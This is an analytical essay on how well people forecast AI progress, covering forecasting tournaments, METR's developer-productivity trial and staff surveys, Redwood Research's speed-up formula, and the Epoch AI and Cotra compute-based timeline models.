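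The revenue forecast was the least accurate, because of two errors of about equal size. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date, since the three companies were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Forecasters also expected revenue to grow 3.4x from that figure, but actual revenue grew about 4.8x over the year. Each error lowered the forecast by a factor of roughly 1.4.

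The AI Digest forecasters were mostly junior people who followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their better results probably owe more to the shorter forecasting period than to that outlook, since respondents who expected this later did slightly better, though by a margin that could easily be chance. The forecasters were most accurate on benchmarks, where they could extend a series of past scores, and less accurate on money and public opinion, so good forecasts of AI progress may depend a good deal on the trends that forecasters start from.

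### Reports of one's own speed-up

Self-reports are easier to test in principle, because an experimenter can measure how long people take with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this at METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks from their project and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task.

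Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After 246 tasks, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were working about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5.

The programmers' time estimates for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged how much difference AI made to those times, which they never had a chance to observe because nobody does the same task twice under both conditions. Anyone estimating how much AI has sped someone up has to make that comparison.

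Outside experts did worse. Becker and colleagues gave 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists a detailed description of the experiment and offered them money for accurate predictions. The economists predicted a time saving of 39% and the machine learning specialists 38%.

The result surprised many people but has held up against the obvious objections. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) considers whether programmers tried harder without AI in order to beat the machine. If so, the effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, but it didn't. The programmers also estimated their times before the random assignment, so the usual optimism about deadlines affects both conditions equally. The size of the slowdown is much less certain than its direction, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving that the programmers believed in.

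The result is better evidence of how well people judge their own speed than of how AI tools affect it. It doesn't show the effect of current tools, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They also worked on large, mature projects, where they had more knowledge than any model could draw on, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result elsewhere.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. In a February update, it estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The missing people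 and tasks are probably those that gain the most from AI, so the true saving is likely larger than the measured one.

Another METR study, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), examines work that seven METR staff did with Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs code with little supervision. It estimates that they saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13, but calls this a soft upper bound on their actual productivity gain. The range between a lower bound near zero and an upper bound of 13x is so wide that a self-report could be badly wrong without anyone being able to show it.

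### Speed and value in staff surveys

The reason METR expects such figures to be too high is that people change what they do when a task becomes cheap. In its survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours of a working week building a website with AI. If the website would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the calculation for the week is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

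The researcher can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast, but the website would not have existed without AI and may have added almost nothing to the research. Such cases are why METR asked about value as well as speed, and they help explain why the reported gains in value were much smaller.

Answers about value may also be inaccurate. Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The first figure is almost the same as the gain that programmers in the randomized trial had predicted in early 2025, when AI was slowing them down. The two groups did different work, so the survey answers could still be right, but the comparison shows that agreement between two sets of self-reports is weak evidence that they are accurate.

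METR looked at the seven respondents who claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more questions about value. It could inspect the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more. It thought another respondent did have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, though the increase was probably in quantity and not in value. It couldn't tell for the remaining two.

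METR's employees gave the lowest answers of any group. METR leans towards thinking they learned from the earlier trial and moved closer to the truth, but they may have overcorrected. The sample is also far from representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

Staff surveys can err in the other direction when a low answer is convenient. Early in 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same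 box as one who thought it was 0.1%.

The survey's framing also leaned towards reassurance. Its title referred to ASL-4, a level of capability at which Anthropic requires stricter safeguards, and employees read at the start that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five employees initially answered higher than "<50%". Anthropic followed up with them by direct message and reported that none of the survey's participants thought the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of them had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing response as a no.

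METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and several months of public use. The survey could not have established that conclusion, and it is not evidence that employees are generally cautious about AI. People's answers to such surveys depend on the options offered and on what their employer will do with the answers.

### From a faster researcher to faster progress

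Even if a researcher's report of working four times as fast is accurate, algorithmic progress at the company won't be four times as fast, because researchers have to test new ideas in training runs and the company has no more chips than before.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a rough formula for the difference:

speed of algorithmic progress = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

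If AI makes researchers work four times as fast as they would without it, and compute for experiments stays the same, algorithmic progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. AI progress as a whole speeds up less, because faster researchers don't make training runs larger, and Redwood Research attributes about a third of AI progress to larger runs. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

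The exponents are informed guesses. Redwood Research considers values between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for researchers' speed, which would put the overall figure between 1.3x and 2.1x. Anthropic reaches a similar result in its technical report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff reported productivity gains of around 4x on average, with a wide spread, but the company estimates that its overall progress was less than twice as fast.

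Confusing researchers' speed with the speed of progress has a large effect on a forecast, because a speed-up in progress multiplies the exponent of the yearly gain. Suppose algorithms would improve 3x a year without help from AI. If progress becomes 2.1 times as fast, the yearly gain is 3^2.1, or about 10x. Mistaking the researchers' fourfold speed-up for a fourfold speed-up in progress would give 3^4, or 81x.

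In late 2024, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems come to do most AI research, surveyed four researchers at leading AI companies about how much AI assistance was multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress. Their estimates, which were supposed to cover each researcher's whole company, were about 1.1x to 1.2x. The scenario's forecasters judged from the other responses that at least two of the researchers had not understood the difference between faster work and faster progress. The forecasters used 1.05x for December 2024, partly because they thought the estimates were probably too high and partly because they were measuring against slightly newer AI tools.

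With so few respondents, one more answer can change the overall result. A fuller list that ran to March 2025 contained five responses, from about 1.05x to 2x, and the lowest came from someone who had already left the leading AI companies. Confusing personal speed-up with the speed-up in algorithmic progress caused little error while the numbers were small. Redwood Research's formula converts a personal speed-up of 1.2x into 1.1x for algorithmic progress, so a respondent who reported 1.2x by mistake would be only slightly too high. With a personal speed-up of 4x, the same mistake would make the answer nearly twice as high as it should be.

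Respondents may also use different comparisons to measure "uplift". Redwood Research distinguishes between making every employee faster, hiring more employees of the same quality, and doing last week's tasks without AI. Having ten times as many employees achieves less than making the same employees ten times as fast, because much of research has to happen in sequence. Redwood Research guesses that AI was as valuable as making Anthropic's employees about 1.55 times as fast at everything, and it suspects that well-informed employees would answer closer to 1.5x than to 4x if they were given that definition.

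### Why ask experts at all?

A trend in benchmark scores can't reflect a method that no released model has used. When OpenAI announced o3, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. No line through the earlier scores would have predicted that jump, but the people who built the model presumably expected it. Insiders may also know that a promising method has failed or that a large training run is late.

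Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gives an example of evidence that only insiders can provide. The measured capabilities of the company's models had risen faster than before, and Anthropic wanted to know whether AI assistance was responsible. Test scores couldn't show the cause, so it interviewed the people who had made the main advances, and they said they had received no significant help from AI. This kind of evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, so readers mostly have to trust its account.

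The tournament also provides some evidence that knowledge of the subject helps. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but on the four AI results in the table above, experts on average gave the true outcome two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, though this was still too low. Academic specialists in 2022 would not have known what the leading companies were working on, so this is at most a hint of what those companies' researchers could contribute.

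### Getting better answers

The most useful change would be to ask questions whose answers can be checked later, like Scher's about the least compute needed to reach a specific score by a specific date. Respondents should be free to give any probability, as METR recommended to Anthropic. METR also plans to survey the same workers again and compare their forecasts with their later reports. This would reveal people who contradict themselves, but it would only compare one self-report with another.

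A good forecasting record is reassuring if it comes from similar questions. The superforecasters had excellent records and still gave the AI results an average probability of less than 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so the tournament's early results are of little help in deciding whose long-term views to believe.

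It also helps to split the question into parts. An interviewer could ask researchers how much faster they work and how far progress depends on compute, then do the multiplication for them. Others can then see which part of an answer they disagree with. In the revenue forecasts, for example, the outdated starting figure and the low growth rate were separate errors. Redwood Research would prefer to hear from employees who understand the definitions, even if they are an unrepresentative group. METR suggests asking managers and people who study productivity, because they may be less inclined to judge by how fast their own work feels.

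Paying experts for accuracy is only a limited remedy. Those who predicted the result of METR's trial could earn up to $50, or $100 in some cases, with a deduction that grew with the square of their error. An error of 0.3 in the predicted ratio of times would have cost someone on the lower rate only $4.50. Larger rewards might make people think harder, but they still wouldn't know how long the work takes without AI. For surveys, METR has proposed giving respondents a real stake in their answers. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, but the question was hypothetical. METR suggests actually taking the tools away from some respondents for a month, so that everyone has a reason to answer honestly.

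Companies could also make their employees' estimates easier to check. In its review, METR recommends that Anthropic report direct measures such as its algorithmic efficiency over time. Outsiders could then see whether the staff who claim the largest gains work where algorithms are improving fastest.

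## How much does the choice of source change a predicted date?

In one model of when transformative AI will arrive, replacing measured trends with forecasts from the 2022 tournament moved the median date from 2036 to 2065 using superforecasters' forecasts and to 2052 using experts'. Slower algorithmic progress was the second-largest cause of the delay, just behind slower growth in spending. The two effects are hard to separate because the rate of algorithmic progress matters much more when compute is growing slowly.

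### A simple calculation

Suppose a capability needs G more orders of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute than developers have today. If training compute grows by c OOM per year and algorithms add r OOM per year, then:

years to reach the capability = G / (c + r)

The table illustrates this with a gap of 6 orders of magnitude (OOM). It is not a forecast, because nobody knows the size of the gap and the rates are unlikely to stay constant.

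| Algorithmic progress (OOM per year) | Years if compute grows 0.7 OOM per year | Years if compute grows 0.2 OOM per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.145 (middle of the superforecasters' range) | 7.1 | 17.4 |
| 0.43 (language-model trend for 2012–2023) | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| 1.0 (Anson Ho's guess) | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The choice of rate for algorithmic progress changes the predicted date by less than four years if compute grows by 0.7 OOM (5x) a year, and by more than twelve years if it grows by 0.2 OOM (about 1.6x) a year. The higher compute growth rate is at the top of recent estimates, and the lower is roughly what better hardware alone would provide if spending stopped rising. The slowest and fastest rates of algorithmic progress in the table are both expert judgements, with the measured trend between them, so relying on experts doesn't always mean a later date.

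The difference between the dates implied by two rates, r₁ and r₂, is:

G × (r₂ − r₁) / ((c + r₁) × (c + r₂))

The difference between the predicted dates is small when compute grows quickly, because both terms in the denominator are large. The difference is also proportional to the gap. For a capability only 1 OOM away, the slowest and fastest rates in the table would give dates about seven months apart with fast compute growth and two years apart with slow growth.

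### How the Direct Approach model works

The dates of 2036, 2052 and 2065 come from the Direct Approach model, which Epoch AI released in May 2023. In this model, transformative AI means AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. The model's four parts cover the compute required, algorithmic progress, spending on training and the amount of compute a dollar buys.

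The compute requirement comes from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Epoch AI reasons that a model would probably be transformative if it could write scientific work that human judges can't tell from an expert's. As a model's loss falls, a judge has to read more of its output to identify it reliably. The requirement therefore depends on how much text the model must produce without being identified, and how much compute it needs to do that.

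A typical scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long, and Epoch AI's 80% interval for how long a model must fool a human judge runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Human judges need more text than a perfect statistical judge to identify a model's writing, about 53 times as much according to the median answer in a poll of Epoch AI's staff. To fool a person for 5,600 tokens, a model would therefore need to fool the perfect judge for only about 105. Epoch AI calls this factor perhaps the most subjective in its forecasting model.

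Epoch AI treats the resulting requirement as a soft upper limit, because other ways to automate research may take less compute than imitating human text. On a logarithmic scale, it therefore shrinks the distance between the requirement and 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time, to five sevenths of its original length. For example, a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30 FLOP.

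For algorithmic progress, the model multiplies a baseline rate by the domain transfer multiplier, which adjusts for differences between image recognition and more general systems. The multiplier comes from another staff poll and has a median of about two thirds in the published specification. Progress slows as it approaches a limit, which has a median of about five orders of magnitude.

Spending on the largest training run starts at about $60 million and grows until it nears a maximum share of world output. The median for that maximum in the specification is about 0.14%, or $165 billion at 2023 levels. The model then converts this spending into FLOP using projections of chip performance.

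Epoch AI runs the model many times, drawing a new value for each uncertain input from its range. In each run, transformative AI arrives in the first year when:

algorithmic gain × spending × FLOP per dollar > required FLOP

The probability of arrival by a given year is the share of runs that cross the requirement by then. Epoch AI says the results illustrate what a well-informed extrapolation would predict and are not its staff's overall view.

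### Trend inputs and tournament inputs

Hadshar kept most of the model but replaced three inputs with the tournament's forecasts. No tournament question covered the compute requirement, so all three versions use Epoch AI's.

| Input | Epoch AI's default | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline algorithmic progress (OOM per year) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Current spending on the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
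| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91.4% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |

Another of Hadshar's tables has 0.35 to 0.75 as the default for algorithmic progress. Epoch AI got that range by polling its own researchers and used it in the model until 31 July 2023, according to its log of changes. It then switched to 0.21 to 0.65, based on the measured trend in computer vision. Hadshar's post appeared three weeks later, so the higher range is probably left over from an earlier draft.

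The default now used as "the trend" in the comparison had therefore recently replaced a faster expert estimate. The middle of the staff poll was 0.55 OOM per year, compared with 0.43 for the range based on the trend and 0.145 for the superforecasters. The staff and the superforecasters differed more from each other than either did from the trend.

The three sets of inputs give these results:

| Output | Epoch AI's default | Superforecasters | Experts |
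|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival year | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Each figure is an average of five runs, because the simulation's results vary slightly from run to run. The choice of inputs matters less for later dates. The superforecasters' inputs lower the probability by 32 percentage points for 2050 but by only 14 for 2100, since even slow growth can close a large gap if it lasts long enough.

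The tournament ranges are also too narrow, for the reasons given earlier about percentiles of a level and percentiles of growth. Wider ranges would include more runs with fast progress, and probably more early arrivals.

Hadshar also changed the inputs one at a time. Growth in spending affected the results most, followed closely by algorithmic progress, while current spending made very little difference. Spending growth ranked first even though the algorithmic rates differ more than the spending rates when both are in the same units. This is because Hadshar left the domain transfer multiplier in place, which reduced every algorithmic rate by about a third and so shrank the differences between them.

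| Middle of the range (OOM per year) | Epoch AI's default | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Algorithmic progress before the multiplier | 0.43 | 0.145 | 0.19 |
| Algorithmic progress after the multiplier | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

After the multiplier is applied, the superforecasters' estimates are 0.19 below the default for algorithms and 0.17 below it for spending. The experts' estimates are 0.16 below the default for both.

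The effects of the two inputs can't simply be added together. Take a gap of 9 OOM, which reproduces the default's 13-year wait from 2023, and suppose that hardware improves by 0.18 OOM per year:

| Inputs | Total growth (OOM per year) | Years to close 9 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| All defaults | 0.68 | 13.2 |
| Superforecasters' spending growth | 0.51 | 17.6 |
| Superforecasters' algorithmic progress | 0.49 | 18.4 |
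| Both | 0.32 | 28.1 |

Slower algorithmic progress and slower spending growth each delay the date by about five years on their own, but together they delay it by fifteen. Slower algorithmic progress adds 5.2 years if spending keeps growing at the default rate and 10.5 years if spending grows more slowly, so no single number of years can be attributed to the algorithmic rate. Starting from $35 million instead of $60 million adds only four to nine months, because the difference is 0.23 orders of magnitude.

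This simple calculation leaves out limits on growth and uncertainty about the gap. The full model includes both, and its median moved by 29 years. In the full model, spending also ranked slightly ahead of algorithms.

Switching from one measured trend to another can also change the predicted date. The default range for spending growth was originally based on the largest training runs. In October 2023, Epoch AI judged the trend for all significant training runs a better guide and switched to it, which raised the range from 34–91% to 146–246% a year. It also revised the range for algorithmic progress to 0.244–0.775 OOM per year. With these inputs and some smaller fixes, the median date for transformative AI is 2029, and the probability that it arrives by 2030 is 57%.

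The middle of the spending range rose from 0.21 to 0.47 orders of magnitude per year. The two measured trends differ by 0.26, which is more than the 0.17 gap between the older trend and the superforecasters. The median date moved by only seven years because extra growth brings the date forward less when growth is already fast.

### The forecasters' own conclusions

The tournament's participants also said directly how likely they thought transformative AI was, in a survey at the end. Their answers were far below what the model produces from their own inputs, as Hadshar reports:

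| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the group's inputs: transformative AI by 2070 | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer: artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| Direct answer: transformative AI by 2070 | 3.75% | 16% |
| Direct answer: a year of economic growth above 15% by 2100 | 3% | 10% |

The survey respondents aren't an unusually sceptical subset. Using only their forecasts as inputs, the model gives 54% for superforecasters and 64% for experts. In one passage, Hadshar gives the model's figures as 35% and 46%, which conflicts with the post's own tables. The 35% and 46% may come from an earlier version, since Epoch AI lowered the compute requirement on 31 July, but even they would be far above the direct answers.

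Part of the difference comes from what each forecast counts as transformative AI. The survey's definition required world output in some year to exceed the highest earlier level by more than 15%. In the model, transformative AI arrives as soon as someone could afford the necessary training run. Companies would still have to train and deploy the system, and growth could stay below 15% for a long time because of laws, equipment shortages or slow adoption.

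The survey's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was somewhat closer to the model's. It required cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, which is more than three times the chance they gave growth above 15% but still far below 53%.

Doubt about the model could explain the rest. Hadshar thinks the forecasters would probably reject its assumptions, judging by their comments during the tournament. They might believe that imitating scientific papers isn't enough to do science, or that training compute isn't the main obstacle.

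To see how much doubt this would take, suppose a forecaster thinks the model is right with probability p and that transformative AI is impossible by 2070 if the model is wrong. For the superforecasters:

p × 53% = 3.75%

so p is about 7%. For the experts, it is about 25%. Any chance of transformative AI in the cases where the model is wrong would make p lower still. With the AGI answers instead, p is about 25% for superforecasters and 38% for experts. That isn't an unreasonable amount of trust in a model that depends on a staff poll about how slowly people recognise machine-written text.

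People who build such models tend to discount them much less. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will fully automate coding at an AI company. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its creators, the model gives a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. Lifland moves his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data, and his 90th percentile to 2085. A model's creators are likely to trust it more than outsiders do, but a discount that moves the median by less than two years and mostly stretches the tail is very different from one that cuts 53% to 3.75%.

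Some of the forecasters' answers were also inconsistent. Both groups gave a higher probability to growth above 15% by 2070 than by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. If the same people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves, because a group's median can be lower for the later date only if at least one member gave that date a lower probability.

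Other contradictions are larger. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The experts who took the survey put the chance of growth above 15% by 2100 at 10%, down from 16.9% during the tournament.

Another tournament question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) gives the superforecasters' probabilities as 20.5% by 2050 and about 74% by 2100. A consistent forecast for 2070 would lie between those figures, so it could easily be close to the model's 53%. Bostrom might accept a system that couldn't replace all human labour, but when a change in wording moves the answer from 13% to above 20%, it's hard to treat any of the direct answers as the group's settled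 view.

The different definitions and doubt about the model probably explain most of the 49-point difference. The clearest contradiction, between 3.75% and 3%, is only 0.75 points. But the Bostrom question shows that inconsistency could also matter a lot, and the survey results don't let us separate its effect from that of the definitions.

Combining forecasts from people with different views of the world also creates a problem. People who think transformative AI is unlikely will expect companies to spend less on it. If they came to believe Epoch AI's compute requirement, they would presumably expect investors to notice the opportunity and would raise their spending forecasts. The date of 2065 combines Epoch AI's compute requirement with the superforecasters' spending forecasts, and perhaps nobody believes both. It is useful for testing the model's sensitivity, but the superforecasters' direct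 answers, despite their faults, are a better guide to their opinion.

### Spending and efficiency since 2022

The spending forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Hadshar cites, GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. The forecasters couldn't have known this, because OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-4. But they also expected spending to grow very slowly. At 8.7% a year, the middle of their range, $35 million would grow to only about $300 million by 2050.

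The forecasters knew about trends in spending, but several thought the trend had already ended. One team calculated that the largest training run in 2021 would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion if an earlier trend had continued, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Others noted that costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that there might not be enough text to train larger models. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, a model from earlier in 2022.

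Some also expected better algorithms to hold spending down, because companies would need less compute for the same result. Epoch AI's model draws the two growth rates independently, so it doesn't represent this belief. In practice, companies have used both more efficient methods and larger budgets to build more capable models.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes more recent Epoch AI figures of 3.6x a year for growth in training compute and 3.0x for algorithmic progress. If hardware accounts for 1.5x of the growth in compute, spending must grow 2.4x a year, an increase of 140%. That is well above the 34–91% in the original default and slightly below the revised range of 146–246%. The highest figure in either tournament range was 19.5%. The measured trend for the largest runs was therefore also too slow, but by much less than the forecasters' judgement.

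The evidence on efficiency is weaker. A rate of 3.0x a year is 0.48 OOM, close to the middle of Epoch AI's default range and more than twice the top of the superforecasters' range. But this figure is a trend estimate for language models, so it doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's default, which is also based on trends. The tournament's question about image recognition still has no measured answer.

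Tom Davidson's forecasting model, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, originally gave 2040 for AGI with his chosen settings. The AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms then both improved faster than expected, and that updating the model with newer figures moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In most simulations of the project's own model, software accounts for most future progress, so the algorithmic rate is especially important there.

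Because spending is growing fast, the disagreement about algorithmic progress currently has less effect on the predicted date. For the 9 OOM gap without the domain transfer multiplier, the superforecasters' spending growth gives 25 years at an algorithmic rate of 0.145 OOM a year and 13 years at 0.48. If compute instead grows 3.6x a year, the same two rates give 13 and 9 years, so the choice of source changes the date by about four years instead of twelve.

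Spending on training runs can't outgrow the economy forever. If the cost of the largest run grew 2.4x a year from $60 million in 2023, it would reach $165 billion, the median limit in Epoch AI's specification, in about 2032. After that, compute would grow by only about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, from better hardware and economic growth, and the arrival date of any capability still out of reach would depend mostly on the rate of algorithmic progress.

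## Did a forecast that discounted the measured trend turn out too slow?

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. She assumed that algorithms would improve by 1.2x to 1.4x a year, a discount from the 1.7x in the best measurement available to her. Later measurements of language models give about 3x, so her rate looks much too slow. But the discount accounts for only about a third of the shortfall, and the rest is the gap between the 1.7x measurement and the later ones. It is too early to tell whether her date was wrong.

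### The biological anchors model

Cotra's report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, treats compute as the main obstacle to transformative AI and uses this measurable quantity to forecast when it will arrive. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, then looked for the year in which a company could afford that much, given cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms. She defined transformative AI as AI that would raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it wherever it was profitable.

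Nobody knew how much compute would be required, so Cotra weighted six guesses based on biology. One is the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, and another is all the computation performed over evolution. Others start from a network about as powerful as the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that if human-level AI performs 10^16 operations per second and each parameter contributes about ten of them, the network has 10^15 parameters. The compute needed to train it depends on the "horizon", roughly how long the network must work before it gets one useful piece of feedback.

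Each guess has its own rate of algorithmic progress and its own limit on the total gain:

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Room to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 2 OOM |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 | 3 years | 2 OOM |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 OOM |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 OOM |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 | 2 years | 4 OOM |
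| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 5 OOM |

Cotra reasoned that if the requirement is already low, there is less waste left for better algorithms to remove.

### Why she chose a slower rate

Cotra's main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for image recognition. Their paper also includes a longer series on linear programming, a type of optimisation problem. Between 1996 and 2017, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of these problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months. The only other study Cotra knew of was Katja Grace's from 2013, which covers six areas of computing, mostly outside machine learning. She didn't examine it in detail and relied on the view of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, that it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

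She then lengthened these times, mainly because nobody could work directly on transformative AI, so any savings would have to come from other work. For example, a better design for image classifiers might happen to suit a far more general system. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control, according to the passage of her report quoted in Astral Codex Ten.

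These reasons are sensible, but they all favour a slower rate. Cotra expected some readers to adjust towards a faster one, and there was a case for doing so because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019.

### The tournament's inputs

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a faster rate of algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but they were slower on everything else. Hadshar put their median forecasts into Cotra's model and left her compute requirements unchanged:

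| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Probability that the compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
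| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The forty-year difference comes mostly from forecasts of spending and hardware prices. The superforecasters predicted faster algorithmic progress, but not enough to offset their forecast that spending would take more than eight years to double. Some of the gap in FLOP per dollar exists because the tournament asked for a chip's retail price, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

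Hadshar also applied a discount like Cotra's to the superforecasters' rate of algorithmic progress, and the results barely changed. This is a first hint that the rate influences this model less than the retrospectives suggest.

### What the retrospectives blame

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in February 2026 that Cotra had got most of the difficult parts right, including the importance of compute and the growth of data centres. He blames her forecast's late date on her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was 30% a year (1.3x) against his 200% (3x). He thinks she and Tom Davidson, who published a successor to her model in 2023, were both fairly close on spending and the price of compute but left out the growing length of training runs.

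Davidson's model also counts the work that AI systems do before they can automate all cognitive tasks. His report for Open Philanthropy estimates that going from AI that can automate 20% of these tasks to AI that can automate all of them takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. Partial automation speeds up research along the way, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten.

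Alexander's figures come from a 2025 report card on Davidson's model by John Crox, who compared its inputs with Epoch AI's later data. Effective compute grew about 2.5x a year in the original model. Dividing that by 1.3x for algorithms leaves about 1.9x for training compute, so the shortfall can be split in two:

| | Davidson's model | Later Epoch AI figures | Shortfall (OOM per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
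| Training compute | 1.9x | 3.6x | 0.27 |
| Algorithms | 1.3x | 3.0x | 0.36 |
| Effective compute | 2.5x | 10.7x | 0.63 |

Algorithms account for 57% of the shortfall and compute for 43%. Alexander is right that algorithms were the largest single error, but the compute errors together were nearly as large.

With Davidson's preferred settings, the model predicted full automation of the economy in 2040. When Crox assumed faster growth in both compute and algorithms, the date moved to late 2034. He also lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, because he judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone gives 2032, and combining it with the faster growth gives late 2028. The lower requirement therefore moves the date more than the faster growth does, but it rests on a judgement that Crox considers debatable.

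### The discount, the benchmark and the limit

Cotra's forecast used a rate of about 0.11 orders of magnitude per year. Hernandez and Brown's trend, measured on image recognition at AlexNet's level, was 0.23, and the later figure for language models is 0.48. Her discount of the measured trend therefore accounts for 0.12 of the 0.37 gap between her rate and the later figure. The remaining 0.25 reflects the weakness of her data, which covered image recognition rather than language models.

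Astral Codex Ten attributes that difference to the easy threshold, since pushing the frontier is harder and leaves more room for improvement. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for treating 3.0x as the true rate. If the estimate can vary tenfold with task difficulty, the rate for transformative AI could be well above or below the rate for predicting text.

The limits in Cotra's model matter too. Take the medium-horizon network and her 2022 estimates for hardware. A billion dollars buys about 10^27.6 FLOP in 2025, after which spending doubles every two years, as her report assumed up to 2040, and prices halve every two and a half. If algorithms improve by r OOM per year:

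log10(required FLOP) = 34.5 − r × (year − 2020)

log10(affordable FLOP) = 27.6 + 0.27 × (year − 2025)

The network becomes affordable when the two are equal. With Cotra's limit, the first line stops falling at 31.5.

| Algorithmic progress | Year, with the limit of 3 OOM | Year, without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 2 years (Cotra) | 2039 | 2039 |
| Halving every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 2039 | 2036 |
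| 3x a year | 2039 | 2031 |

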